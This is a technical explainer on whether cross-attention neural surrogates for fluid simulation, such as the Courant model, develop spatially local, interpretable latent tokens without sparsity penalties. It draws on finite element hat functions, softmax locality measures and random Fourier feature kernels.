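# Can a network's architecture alone produce local, readable internal features, without sparsity or structure penalties?

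## What are local, readable features, and why expect a penalty to be needed?

In physics, a field is a quantity that has a value at every point of a region, such as the velocity of the air around a car or the pressure inside a pump. Engineers compute fields by solving differential equations numerically, which is slow and takes a lot of computation. A neural surrogate is a neural network trained to reproduce a simulator's output with less computation. It usually takes a description of the problem, such as the shape of the object and the conditions at the boundary, and returns the solution field (Weidner, Martin-Ruisanchez et al., *Inpainting physics*, 2026). According to *Cross-Domain Pretraining for Steady-State Neural CFD Surrogates* (2026), the main weakness of surrogates for fluid flow is that they generalise poorly to shapes and applications outside the training set.

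When a surrogate goes wrong, an engineer can usually learn little by looking inside it, because few or none of the thousands of internal numbers it computes correspond to a particular place or physical structure. *Courant* (Kumar, Bjorgaard and colleagues, 2026) describes a surrogate of the same name that seems to be an exception. The paper reports that this surrogate's internal components divide space among themselves, although it was trained only to predict accurately. If that is right, a network's architecture (the way it is built) may be enough to produce parts that people can read.

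### Latent tokens and cross-attention

A simulation mesh can have hundreds of thousands of cells. Many surrogates compress their input into a much smaller set of internal vectors, called latent tokens. Courant uses 64 tokens, each a list of 128 numbers, for a two-dimensional flow on a mesh of roughly 2,000 cells. Each Courant token starts from a position in space, called its anchor.

To predict the field at a position x, the network has to turn the tokens back into a physical value. Courant does this by cross-attention, which works as follows:

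1. The network represents x as a vector and multiplies that vector by a learned matrix. The result is the query. (Courant represents x by random Fourier features, which are sines and cosines of the position at randomly drawn frequencies.)
2. It multiplies each token by a second learned matrix to get the token's key, and by a third to get the token's value.
3. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by the square root of the vectors' length. This gives one score sₖ per token.
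4. It converts the scores into attention weights with the softmax function, wₖ(x) = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), and adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight.

Suppose four tokens have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 at one point in space. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, which sum to one. If the tokens' values represent velocities of 10, 5, 0 and −10 metres per second, the prediction is 6.4 + 1.2 + 0 − 0.3 = 7.3 metres per second. The four terms are the tokens' contributions at that point. A token's value is the same at every point, so the spatial shape of its contribution comes entirely from its attention weight. Most models run several of these computations, called heads, in parallel and combine the results. Courant has three heads.

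A contribution in this sense exists only if nothing nonlinear follows the weighted sum. An affine decoder, which only adds up weighted token values and a constant, meets this condition, and Courant uses one by design. In the *SMART* (2026) surrogate, each position also draws on latent tokens by cross-attention, independently of all other positions. But the result then passes through a small network, so the prediction does not split into one term per token.

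### Global modes and hat functions

Numerical analysts were writing fields as sums of simple functions long before neural networks, and they have two quite different ways of doing it.

One way to build a function is to add up functions that extend over the whole region, as a Fourier series does with sines and cosines. The textbook chapter *Finite element basis functions* gives the example u(x) = 4 sin(πx/2) − ½ sin(2πx). Changing the coefficient 4 changes u almost everywhere.

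Proper orthogonal decomposition (POD) also builds a field from global functions, but it derives them from data. The analyst collects snapshots of a flow at many moments, subtracts the average, and computes the spatial patterns, or modes, that capture the most remaining energy with the fewest modes. The field is approximately the average plus Σ aᵣ(t) φᵣ(x), where each mode φᵣ is fixed in space and its coefficient aᵣ varies in time. Taira, Hemati and colleagues (2019), in *Modal Analysis of Fluid Flows*, applied POD to the flow behind a cylinder, which sheds vortices regularly. From 325 snapshots, the first two modes captured 94.84% of the energy of the fluctuations, four captured 98.68% and six captured 99.85%. An earlier overview by Taira, Brunton and colleagues (2017), also titled *Modal Analysis of Fluid Flows*, shows the separated flow over a tilted wing reconstructed quite faithfully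 from the average and two modes.

POD modes are readable in the sense that an engineer can plot them and follow their coefficients over time. But they are not local, because each one stretches along the wake, and the velocity at any spot there mixes contributions from all of them. They are also optimal only for the flow in the snapshots, and a disturbed flow may require more modes.

The finite element method, widely used in engineering simulation, uses local functions instead. It divides the region into small pieces and gives each corner point, or node, a function that equals one there and falls linearly to zero at the neighbouring nodes, called a hat function for its shape. On a line with nodes a distance h apart, the hat at node xᵢ is φᵢ(x) = max(1 − |x − xᵢ|/h, 0), the form that *Product Enrichment of Spline Spaces for IGA* (2026) uses. With nodes at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the hat at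 0.25 has the value 0.8 at x = 0.3, the hat at 0.5 has the value 0.2, and the other three are zero. The approximated field at 0.3 is therefore 0.8 times its value at 0.25 plus 0.2 times its value at 0.5. Every coefficient is easy to interpret because it is the value of the field at that node.

The mathematician Richard Courant, whose name the surrogate shares, had an early version of this idea. *Eighty Years of the Finite Element Method* (Liu, Li and Park, 2021) traces it to his May 1941 lecture on the twisting of a cylinder, published in 1943, in which he defined his trial functions on small triangles. The space of continuous functions that are linear on each triangle is still called the Courant element (Chen and Huang, *Basics on Finite Elements*, 2023).

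Ordinary neural networks are closer to the global family. Their most common building block, the rectified linear unit, is a ramp that is zero up to some point and then rises without end. *Stable Parametrization of Continuous and Piecewise-Linear Functions* (Goujon, Campos and Unser, 2022) compares local hat functions with ramps on the same jagged curve. Moving one data point changed one hat but three ramps.

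### Partition of unity, compact support and effective locality

Hat functions have two properties that are easy to confuse. The first is that they are non-negative and sum to one at every point, as 0.8 and 0.2 do above. A set of functions with this property is called a partition of unity. *Partition of Unity Neural Networks for Interpretable Classification with Explicit Class Regions* (Aldroubi, 2026) starts with the simplest case, which divides a space into regions and gives each region a function that is one inside it and zero outside. Smooth, overlapping functions that sum to one make the boundaries between regions gradual instead of sharp.

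The second property is compact support, which means each hat is exactly zero outside a bounded neighbourhood of its node. A partition of unity can lack this property. For example, four constant functions, each equal to 0.25, sum to one everywhere, but none of them is zero anywhere. This matters for attention because softmax weights always sum to one but can still be spread evenly over all the tokens.

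Softmax weights cannot have compact support in the strict sense either, since an exponential is never exactly zero. They can still be effectively local, meaning that nearly all of a function's size lies in a small region. A Gaussian, for example, falls to about 1% of its peak at three standard deviations from the centre. *Approximate Approximations from scattered data* treats rapidly decaying functions that are nonzero everywhere, and shows how to build an approximate partition of unity from them. A claim of effective locality needs to give numbers for "nearly all" and "small", since neither has a fixed threshold.

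Effective locality would be enough for practical purposes. Kumar and colleagues want the network's internal organisation to be legible enough for people to check results and diagnose failures, even if engineers don't understand every step of the computation. If the predicted pressure is wrong beside one plate in a branched duct, an engineer with a local decomposition can inspect the few tokens that contribute there, whereas with a global one any component could be responsible. Engineers could also validate the network by comparing a token's region and behaviour with a structure they already know, such as the thin, slow layer of fluid along a wall. A surrogate in service has no simulator to compare with, so Kumar and colleagues propose monitoring its internal state for signs that a prediction has drifted. Local tokens can also save work. Weidner and colleagues built tokens from local neighbourhoods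 of the mesh, so they can edit one part of a blood vessel's geometry and reuse the tokens for the rest.

### Two measures of concentration

The effective number of tokens at a point is the exponential of the entropy of the attention weights there, exp(−Σ wₖ ln wₖ), where a zero weight adds nothing to the sum. It is 1 when one token has all the weight and n when n tokens share it equally. For comparison, the hats at x = 0.3 have an effective number of 1.6, and the number never exceeds 2 on a line because at most two hats overlap at any point.

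The inverse participation ratio (IPR) of a list of numbers, which may include negative ones, is the sum of their fourth powers divided by the square of the sum of their squares, Σw⁴ / (Σw²)². It equals 1 when only one entry is nonzero and 1/n when all n entries have the same size. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) used it to track how the input weights of single neurons gather into small patches during training. For a surrogate, the natural list is one token's contribution at every mesh point. If that contribution has equal size at 10 of 1,000 points and is zero elsewhere, its IPR is 0.1.

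| Four weights | Effective number | Inverse participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.64, 0.24, 0.09, 0.03 | 2.6 | 0.76 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 | 0.25 |

The softmax weights in the third row show that the measures are not interchangeable. Small entries add noticeably to the entropy but almost vanish when raised to the fourth power, so the effective number of tokens is between two and three, while the IPR indicates that one token dominates.

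Neither measure depends on distance. A point that gives half its weight to a nearby token and half to one at the far end of the region has an effective number of 2, the same as a point that splits its weight evenly between two neighbours. Shuffling the mesh points leaves a contribution's IPR unchanged. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026), a study of image networks, therefore reports both the average distance over which attention acts and the entropy of that attention. An attention head can be local but diffuse, with its weight spread over many close neighbours.

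The IPR also depends on the basis used to write the list. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) applies it to networks that learn addition with wrap-around, as on a clock face. These networks' weights are periodic waves spread over all the inputs, so their IPR is high only after a Fourier transform, which turns each wave into a few sharp peaks. A high IPR therefore shows concentration in the chosen basis, and a separate check is needed to show concentration in space.

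### Penalties, forced locality and permitted locality

Local structure inside a network can come from a penalty, a term added to the training loss to encourage a property other than accuracy. The most common is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values of some internal numbers, multiplied by a constant that sets the penalty's importance. It pushes many of those numbers to zero.

The architecture can also force locality. In a convolutional network, each unit receives input from only a small patch, so its input weights are local before training and stay local. A distance window has a similar effect on attention by reducing the weight of tokens whose anchors lie far from the point. Kumar and colleagues tried an optional Gaussian window of this kind. Local parts are therefore expected in a network with a narrow window, as they are with hat functions.

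Other architectures permit locality without forcing it. In a fully connected layer, every unit receives every input. Ingrosso and Goldt point out that such a layer can imitate a convolution by setting most of its weights to zero, but nothing in its construction makes it do so. Plain cross-attention also lets a point give weight to tokens at any distance. The standard version of Courant is in this group because, for the three main flow problems, it runs with the window switched off and trains on the prediction loss alone. The origin of local parts is an open question only for architectures like these.

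Researchers usually expect local, readable features to require a penalty, based on a long record of results. Ingrosso and Goldt credit Olshausen and Field with showing that an algorithm which maximises the sparseness of neural activity, so that few units are active at once, develops localised detectors like those in the visual cortex. *On How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (2024) describes similar results in artificial networks. L1 penalties on the activity of hidden units produced local detectors in fully connected networks, and later work got them from a sparsity penalty on the weights. Examples without any explicit penalty, including Ingrosso and Goldt's own, came afterwards.

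The sparse autoencoder, today's standard tool for reading trained networks, relies on the same principle. It is a second network that rewrites the first network's internal vectors as combinations of entries from a large dictionary, and a penalty or fixed limit keeps the number of active entries small. Hu and Liu, whom Kumar and colleagues cite, have applied sparse autoencoders to surrogate models of fluid flow.

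Another reason to expect a penalty to be needed is that a prediction loss depends only on the total, not on how the total splits into parts. For example, two hat functions φ₁ and φ₂ that do not overlap can be replaced with (φ₁ + φ₂)/√2 and (φ₁ − φ₂)/√2. With suitable coefficients, the new pair produces exactly the same fields and therefore the same prediction error, but each new function covers both places. An L1 penalty on the coefficients can favor the local pair. To produce a field equal to φ₁, the local pair needs coefficients of 1 and 0, which give a penalty of 1, while the mixed pair needs two coefficients of about 0.71, which give a penalty of about 1.41.

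A sparsity penalty leads to local features when the things that vary in the data are local. If the training data instead contained only fields in which both places rise and fall together, such as φ₁ + φ₂, the penalty would be 2 for the local pair and 1.41 for the mixed pair, so it would favour the spread-out functions.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that every way of splitting the total is equally available to the network. An architecture rules some of them out. For instance, softmax weights are never negative, so a single attention head cannot use φ₁ − φ₂ as a weight. Training also starts from particular random values and moves in small steps, so it may reach some of the remaining solutions much more often than others.

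## What does the architecture guarantee whatever the weights are?

A decoder with one attention head predicts the field at a position x as

u(x) = b + Σₖ wₖ(x) vₖ

Here vₖ is the value of token k, b is a constant offset, and the attention weights wₖ(x) are the softmax of the scores (logits) sₖ(x). The network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, determine the scores, values and offset. Some properties of this formula hold for every choice of parameters, including the random ones a network starts with, so finding such a property in a trained network is not evidence that training produced it.

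### Properties of every softmax decoder

The attention weights always form a partition of unity, because softmax takes positive exponentials and divides each by their total. The prediction is the sum of the offset and one contribution wₖ(x)vₖ per token, so it always splits exactly into those terms. Kumar and colleagues correctly present this split as a guarantee of their affine decoder, but it is just as exact in an untrained Courant.

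Courant's decoder uses a small nonlinear network to process the Fourier features of x as part of computing the query. This network affects the scores, and therefore the shapes of the attention weights. It comes before the weighted sum, so the sum still splits into one term per token.

Softmax also limits the prediction. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, describe the output of attention as a convex combination of the values, an average with non-negative weights that sum to one. If the values run from 1 to 2 and b is zero, the prediction lies between 1 and 2 everywhere.

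The exact split applies only to the quantities the network outputs. For the flow around a cylinder, Courant outputs the two components of velocity. Speed is the length of the velocity vector, so the speeds of the individual contributions don't generally add up to the total speed. For example, contributions of 3 and −3 metres per second along the same axis give a speed of zero rather than 6.

### An example with three anchors

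Suppose a one-dimensional region has anchors p at 0, 0.5 and 1, the scores are −(x − p)²/0.25², the values are 1, 2 and 1, and b is zero. At x = 0.5 the scores are −4, 0 and −4. Softmax turns them into weights of about 0.018, 0.965 and 0.018, and the prediction is 0.018 + 1.929 + 0.018 = 1.965. At x = 0.25, halfway between the first two anchors, the tokens at those anchors each have almost exactly half the weight, and the prediction is about 1.5.

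These scores contain a squared distance, whereas attention computes dot products. Shi and Liao (2026) show in *Learning Theory of Transformers* that ordinary attention can still produce these weights exactly. Expanding the square gives a term in x² that is the same for every token, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output. The remaining terms, 32px − 16p², are the dot product of a query (x, 1) with a key (32p, −16p²).

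The cancellation also makes the weights depend on which anchor is nearer, however far away the anchors are. At x = −1, far outside the row of anchors, the token at 0 still has almost all the weight, whereas a Gaussian bump centred on that anchor would be almost zero.

### Weights that are never zero, or all equal

Softmax weights are never exactly zero, although Kumar and colleagues write that their attention weights have "compact spatial support". In the example, the token anchored at 1 has a weight of about 0.0000001 at x = 0. A computer will round a weight to zero if its score is roughly a hundred below the highest one, but only because the computer's precision is limited. Shi and Liao call their softmax weights "globally supported" and contrast them with the compactly supported bumps in earlier constructions.

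Softmax does not guarantee effective locality either, though the example shows that it is possible. Multiplying all the scores by zero makes every weight 1/3 at every point, or 1/G with G tokens, and the split is still exact. The table shows intermediate cases at x = 0.5.

| Scores multiplied by | Weights at x = 0.5 | Effective number of tokens | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 3.00 | 1.333 |
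| 0.01 | 0.329, 0.342, 0.329 | 3.00 | 1.342 |
| 0.25 | 0.212, 0.576, 0.212 | 2.65 | 1.576 |
| 1 | 0.018, 0.965, 0.018 | 1.19 | 1.965 |
| 2 | 0.0003, 0.9993, 0.0003 | 1.01 | 1.999 |

The gaps between scores, which depend on the parameters, determine how sharply the attention weights concentrate. With more tokens, the same concentration requires larger gaps. If all the other tokens have equal scores, the leading token needs a score 3.6 higher than theirs to get 95% of the attention weight among three tokens, and 7.1 higher among 64.

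### The limit of low temperature

Multiplying the scores by 2 is the same as dividing them by a temperature of 0.5. As the temperature falls towards zero, all the weight shifts to the token with the highest score. In the example, the prediction approaches a step function that is 1 up to x = 0.25, 2 from there to 0.75, and 1 beyond that. *Functional Attention* (Xiao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result that softmax weights sum to one at every temperature and that, in the limit, each weight becomes one where its token has the highest score and zero elsewhere. These limiting weights are the piecewise-constant functions of the simplest finite elements. Weights are exactly zero only in this limit, where they are no longer smooth.

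Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, prove that with fixed keys the regions form a power diagram. This is like dividing a plane by nearest centre, except that each centre also has an offset that can enlarge or shrink its cell. For instance, adding 1 to the middle token's score everywhere moves its boundaries from 0.25 and 0.75 to 0.1875 and 0.8125 without moving any anchor.

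This geometry holds in query space, where every cell is a single convex piece. It need not hold in physical space, because a query can be a nonlinear function of position. For example, if the query is cos(2πx) and a token wins wherever the query exceeds 0.5, the token's cell is one interval of query values but covers a separate patch of physical space around every whole number x.

Su and Liu also prove that raising the temperature does not change which token has the highest weight at each point, and that away from the boundaries the difference between soft and hard attention shrinks exponentially as the temperature falls. The first result affects how to read one of Kumar and colleagues' pictures, a map that colours each point by the token with the highest attention weight. Any softmax decoder assigns every point to a token in this way. The map would be identical for every row of the table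 except the first, although in the second row the leading token has only 34% of the weight. Compact, contiguous regions on the map give some information about the scores, but they don't show that the weights are concentrated.

### The same field with different contributions

The split into contributions is exact, but it is not unique. Add any constant c to every token's value and subtract c from the offset:

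(b − c) + Σₖ wₖ(x)(vₖ + c) = b − c + Σₖ wₖ(x)vₖ + c Σₖ wₖ(x) = u(x)

The last step uses only that the weights sum to one. The field stays the same at every point, while each contribution changes by wₖ(x)c. This direct calculation holds for any one-head softmax decoder with an offset. For the three anchors at x = 0.5, it gives the following.

| c | Offset | Left contribution | Middle contribution | Right contribution | Prediction |
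|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.018 | 1.93 | 0.018 | 1.965 |
| 10 | −10 | 0.19 | 11.58 | 0.19 | 1.965 |
| −2 | 2 | −0.018 | 0 | −0.018 | 1.965 |

In the first row, the middle token produces a bump. In the last row, it contributes nothing anywhere, and the same bump is made from a constant level of 2 with a dip on either side. Both rows give the same field, so a prediction loss cannot distinguish between them. Kumar and colleagues choose which tokens to display by ranking the size of their contributions, and this ranking can therefore change even when the field does not.

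Published decompositions of language models differ in this way. Namazifar and colleagues move the constant that a layer adds to all its values outside the attention sum, as a single offset. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) leaves the constant inside, so each token's term includes a share of it. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) does the same for several heads. Both conventions are algebraically correct. Kumar and colleagues define their offset as the decoder's output when all the tokens are zero. A convention like this selects one split for given parameters, but other parameters that produce the same field can have a different split.

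With one head, the shift changes the size of a contribution but not its spatial shape, which is always that of wₖ(x), so its inverse participation ratio stays the same unless the contribution vanishes. With several heads, as in Courant, the shape can change too. Each head h has its own weights and can have its own shift c_h, so token k's contribution changes by Σ_h w_{h,k}(x) c_h. If the shifts add up to zero, they cancel in the total and the offset stays the same.

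Suppose the example has a second head whose weights are 1/3 everywhere and whose values are zero. Adding 10 to the first head's values and subtracting 10 from the second's leaves the field and the offset unchanged. But the middle token's contribution at x = 0.5 rises from 1.93 to 8.24, and far from its anchor it changes from nearly zero to about −3.33, so the contribution is no longer local. This cannot happen if a token's weights are concentrated in the same small region in every head, so checking that each head's attention weights are local is safer than checking only the summed contributions.

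The shifts do not change the attention weights, but a field does not uniquely determine those either. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) separates each row of weights into a part that affects the output and a part that does not. In the example, the outer tokens both have the value 1, so moving weight from one to the other changes nothing. In a one-head decoder with 64 tokens and two velocity components, the weights at a point have to satisfy only three equations, one for each component and one requiring the weights to sum to 1. That leaves at least 61 independent directions in which the weights could change without altering the prediction there. Not all of these changes are available to the network, because its weights at different points come from the same keys and query function.

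Attention weight alone is also a poor measure of a token's contribution, because a small weight can multiply a large value. If the token at 1 had the value 100, it would contribute 1.77 at x = 0.5, almost as much as the middle token, with less than 2% of the weight. *Contribution Weights* (2026) found that tokens with more attention tended to have smaller values in the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B, with a correlation of −0.29 over 32 sequences of 128 tokens and all layers and heads. The paper concludes that high attention alone does not imply a high contribution. The correlation may differ in size for physical fields, but measuring a token's contribution there still requires both its weight and its value.

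### Tokens share one denominator

The prediction is an exact sum of the tokens' contributions, but removing one token before the softmax also changes the others' contributions, because all the weights share a denominator that includes the exponentials of all the scores. In the example, subtracting the middle token's contribution at x = 0.5 leaves 0.035. Removing the token before the softmax instead gives each outer token half the weight, and the prediction becomes 1. Setting the whole token vector to zero is a third operation, because it changes the key as well as the value. A zero key gives a score of zero, which may be higher than other tokens' scores.

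In a finite element method, changing the value at one node leaves the hat functions unchanged, so the field changes only in the neighbouring elements. Attention has this property only if a token's value changes and its key does not. In Courant, both are computed from the same token, so changing the token usually changes both.

How much this matters depends on how much the tokens overlap. A small increase Δ in token k's score changes token j's weight by approximately −wⱼwₖΔ, which is tiny wherever either weight is tiny. If the attention weights are effectively local, the tokens are nearly independent in the decoder except where they overlap. But Courant's encoder lets the tokens exchange information by self-attention, so a token that affects only one region of the output can contain information about distant parts of the input.

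### What attention can represent

Several theorems use the partition to show how powerful softmax attention is. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Mechanism, Max-Affine Partition, and Universal Approximation*, prove that a single attention head with a linear layer in front can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as desired. They prove it for both self-attention and cross-attention. For self-attention, the construction works as follows:

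1. Divide the region into cells so small that the target function barely changes within any of them.
2. Choose keys so that each point has its highest score for the nearest cell centre.
3. Multiply the scores by a large number, so that nearly all the weight goes to that centre.
4. Store the target function's value at each centre as the corresponding token's value.

The result is close to a lookup table. Shi and Liao keep the overlaps smooth and bound the number of centres needed. For a function of d variables with bounded slope, the bound grows as ε⁻ᵈ, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error in two dimensions multiplies the bound by four. The factor that sharpens the scores, 16 in the three-anchor example, must grow slightly faster than ε⁻².

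Both results show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that standard gradient-based methods may not efficiently find the parameters they construct in their proofs.

The theorems also don't show that good approximation requires a local partition. Wen and Mishra (2026), in *Does Transolver really need a Transformer?*, prove a similar result without locality. They study Transolver, a surrogate that uses softmax to assign mesh points to a small number of groups, G. Their proof sets all the scores to zero, so that every weight is 1/G, and the network can still approximate any continuous mapping from input fields to output fields. The nonlinear networks that Transolver applies at each point provide the rest of the approximation.

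An affine decoder has no such networks after the attention step. With equal weights it could predict only a constant field, so its weights have to vary in space, but they don't have to be local. Two tokens with values 100 and −100 can exactly reproduce any field f whose absolute value stays below 100, using the weights ½(1 + f(x)/100) and ½(1 − f(x)/100), which are positive and sum to one. For the three-anchor field at x = 0.5, the weights are 0.51 and 0.49, and the contributions are 50.98 and −49.02. Both tokens are active everywhere, and their contributions nearly cancel. A flexible enough query network could produce these weights, so accuracy alone does not force an affine decoder to divide up space.

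Liu and colleagues provide some evidence on what training does with this freedom. They trained single-head attention, followed by a small network, on three image datasets with increasing amounts of noise. The matrices that compute the queries and keys became smaller as the noise increased. That fits their prediction that noisy data should lead to softer boundaries, although they measured the size of the matrices and not the boundaries.

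Shi and Liao trained a small transformer to fit eight piecewise-linear functions on a circle and inspected its attention weights directly. They used a squared-error loss with no locality penalty, and 127 tokens with no assigned positions. The attention weights were diffuse at the start. By the end, 25 tokens had enough average weight to count as active, and the weights of many of these formed overlapping, roughly Gaussian bumps in different parts of the circle. So training can produce a local partition that the architecture allows but does not guarantee. But this was one small network on a one-dimensional domain, and each target function was made of eight segments, which may have favoured local weights.

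## Do Fourier embeddings of position make attention local?

Softmax attention can be concentrated or diffuse, depending on the scores. In Courant, the decoder computes its query from random Fourier features of the point x, and each token starts as the same features computed at its anchor p. Even before training, the dot product of two such embeddings is large for nearby positions and small for distant ones. Whether the attention weights follow this pattern depends on how the network transforms the embeddings before computing the scores.

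### How waves add up to a bump

The embedding has d entries, built from d/2 frequency vectors b. Courant draws their components from a standard normal distribution and multiplies them all by a constant σ. Each frequency supplies two entries, cos(2πσ b·x) and sin(2πσ b·x). Each entry is a wave across the whole region, so no single entry is local. The dot product is local for the following reason:

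1. Because cos α cos β + sin α sin β = cos(α − β), each frequency adds cos(2πσ b·(x − p)) to the dot product. This depends only on the difference between the two positions.
2. At x = p every cosine equals 1, so the dot product is exactly d/2. Elsewhere the waves are out of step and partly cancel.
3. For normally distributed frequencies, the average of each cosine is exp(−2π²σ²|x − p|²). The dot product therefore averages (d/2) exp(−2π²σ²|x − p|²).

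This is a Gaussian bump centred on p, with a standard deviation of 1/(2πσ).

*Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (Rahimi and Recht, 2007) introduced random Fourier features to speed up methods that compare data points using a similarity function, or kernel. The method relies on Bochner's theorem, by which every valid kernel that depends only on x − p corresponds to a distribution of frequencies. Normally distributed frequencies give the Gaussian kernel, and other distributions give other shapes. The paper also builds an embedding from randomly shifted grids. On a line, the dot product of two points' embeddings averages to the hat function of the finite element method, which is exactly zero when the points are more than one grid spacing apart. So the choice of embedding determines whether the similarity has compact support.

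*Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains* (Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) derives the same kernel to explain why networks that take a position as input learn fine detail much better from Fourier features than from raw coordinates. *Breaking the Regional Barrier* (2026), a study of air quality forecasting, proves that the suitably scaled dot product converges to the kernel as the number of frequencies grows.

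### Attention as kernel smoothing

Kernel smoothing is an old statistical method for estimating a function at a point x. It averages known values, and gives each value a weight proportional to a kernel K(x, p) that is larger for closer points. Softmax attention has the same form, with K equal to the exponential of the score:

u(x) = Σₖ K(x, pₖ) vₖ / Σₖ K(x, pₖ)

Some researchers approximate K itself with random Fourier features to reduce the compute attention needs. *Flexformer* (2026) does so with a learnable kernel. According to *Quasi Linear Kernel Attention with Infinite Capacity* (2026), one such approximation can produce negative values and become numerically unstable. Courant avoids this because its Fourier features are inside the exponential, which keeps its weights positive.

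To see how local the result is, take one head with d = 128, let the query and key matrices be identity matrices, and let each token equal the embedding of its anchor. Kumar and colleagues list σ = 0.3 for their additional benchmarks. Dividing the dot product by √128 gives these scores:

| Distance from anchor | Average score | Standard deviation of score | Exponential of average score, relative to distance 0 |
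|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.66 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.63 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.0035 |

The random variation comes from using only 64 frequencies. Far from the anchor, it is about 0.5 for any d, but the peak is √d/2, so a wider embedding gives a clearer bump.

This attention is local before any training, but the patches are broad. Suppose 64 anchors form an 8 × 8 grid on a square with sides of length 2. At a central anchor, the average scores give about 90% of the weight to the 21 nearest anchors, and the effective number of tokens is 23. A network with these settings would still have to sharpen its attention considerably before each token had a mostly separate region.

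With Fourier features, the scores also level off at zero as distance grows. In the earlier example with three anchors, they kept falling with the square of the distance, so the nearest token got nearly all the weight even far outside the row. With Fourier features, a distant token gets 1/286 of the weight of a token anchored at x. But Courant's steady-flow models have 256 tokens, and 255 distant tokens together get almost as much weight as the one at x.

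### The width of the bump

The constant σ controls how quickly the similarity falls with distance. With the same d and identity matrices, the average scores are:

| σ | Standard deviation of bump | Score at 0.1 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 5.65 | 5.38 | 4.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 5.56 | 3.63 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 4.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

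A larger σ makes the bump narrower, but it doesn't always make attention more local. On the 8 × 8 grid, a point midway between four anchors is 0.18 away from each. At σ = 3, its average score with those four is only 0.02, far below the random variation of 0.5. Attention there spreads over nearly all the tokens, with slight preferences unrelated to distance. Attention is local everywhere only if the bumps are wide enough to cover the gaps between anchors.

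Researchers normally choose σ for accuracy. Tancik and colleagues found that a network learns too slowly when σ is too small and overfits when it is too large, and that this scale matters much more than the shape of the frequency distribution. *ITNet* (2026), which describes a network built from learnable integrals, compares σ = 1, 10 and 100. Performance was best at σ = 10, and dropped by 1.3% at σ = 1 and 0.6% at σ = 100. These values can't be applied directly to Courant, because the physical width a given σ produces depends on the scale of the coordinates. The results also don't show how local the attention was.

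### Query and key matrices can remove the peak

Real networks don't start with identity query and key matrices. The score is γ(x)ᵀMγ(p)/√d, where γ is the embedding and M is the transposed query matrix times the key matrix. If the two matrices start as independent random numbers with mean zero, M also has mean zero, so the expected score is zero at every distance, including x = p. *Effective Theory of Transformers at Initialization* (2023) derives the same zero mean for transformers in general. If the entries of the two matrices have a variance of 1/128, the scores vary by about 0.5 and the peak of 5.66 is gone, so attention is almost even.

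Larger random matrices can make attention sharp, but in arbitrary places. Zheng, Li and Lucey (2024), in *Convolutional Initialization for Data-Efficient Vision Transformers*, studied this in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and apply attention among them. With random query and key matrices, each patch's attention tended to concentrate on some other patch regardless of distance. The researchers instead fitted the matrices in advance so that each head attended to a nearby patch.

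They then tested a version in which attention depended only on position, using the small-image dataset CIFAR-10. With the query and key weights frozen, accuracy was 61.8% from the random start and 77.8% from the local start. With those weights trained, it was 73.0% and 75.0%. Local attention helped on this task, but training the query and key weights from a random start recovered much of the difference. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) also builds local attention into the starting values.

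Training can produce the alignment required for the bump. Trockman and Kolter (2023), in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, examined vision transformers trained on large image collections. In many heads, the product of the query and key matrices had a clearly positive diagonal and resembled a multiple of the identity plus noise. In language models the diagonal was often negative, so training attention does not always produce this alignment.

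Trockman and Kolter then initialised vision transformers with a query-key product close to the identity, and set the value matrices in a similar way. They calculated that this makes attention tend to follow the similarity of the position embeddings. On CIFAR-10, this initialisation with sinusoidal positions reached 91.4%, compared with 87.4% for sinusoidal positions with ordinary random matrices and 88.7% for the special matrices with random position embeddings. The benefit came from the combination, as the kernel calculation would suggest, but accuracy is only indirect evidence about locality.

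M can also produce patterns other than a bump at the anchor. Rotating each cosine–sine pair by a suitable angle moves the bump a fixed distance from p. Keeping one frequency and suppressing the others turns the score into a single wave, with stripes across the whole region. The Fourier features allow all these patterns, and training has to select among them.

Courant has further steps that can weaken or reshape the bump. A small nonlinear network processes the features of x before they reach the query matrix. The encoder's attention layers also add information to the anchor's embedding, so γ(p) is only part of each token by the time the decoder uses it.

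### Learnable frequencies and a shared embedding

Courant's frequencies are learnable, so the Gaussian formula is exact only for their starting distribution. Whatever the frequencies are, the dot product of two embeddings reaches its maximum at x = p, because no cosine exceeds 1. But the fall-off with distance is not guaranteed. On a line, for example, if every frequency became a multiple of the same number, the peak would repeat at regular intervals.

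The evidence on training the frequencies is mixed. Tancik and colleagues made them trainable for an image-fitting task, but the frequencies stayed close to their initial values and accuracy did not improve. *ITNet* also reports no gain on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Ramasinghe and Lucey (2021), in *A Learnable Radial Basis Positional Embedding for Coordinate-MLPs*, found that training an embedding's parameters together with the network led to severe overfitting. They replaced the waves with localised bumps and chose the bumps' widths using a separate smoothness criterion.

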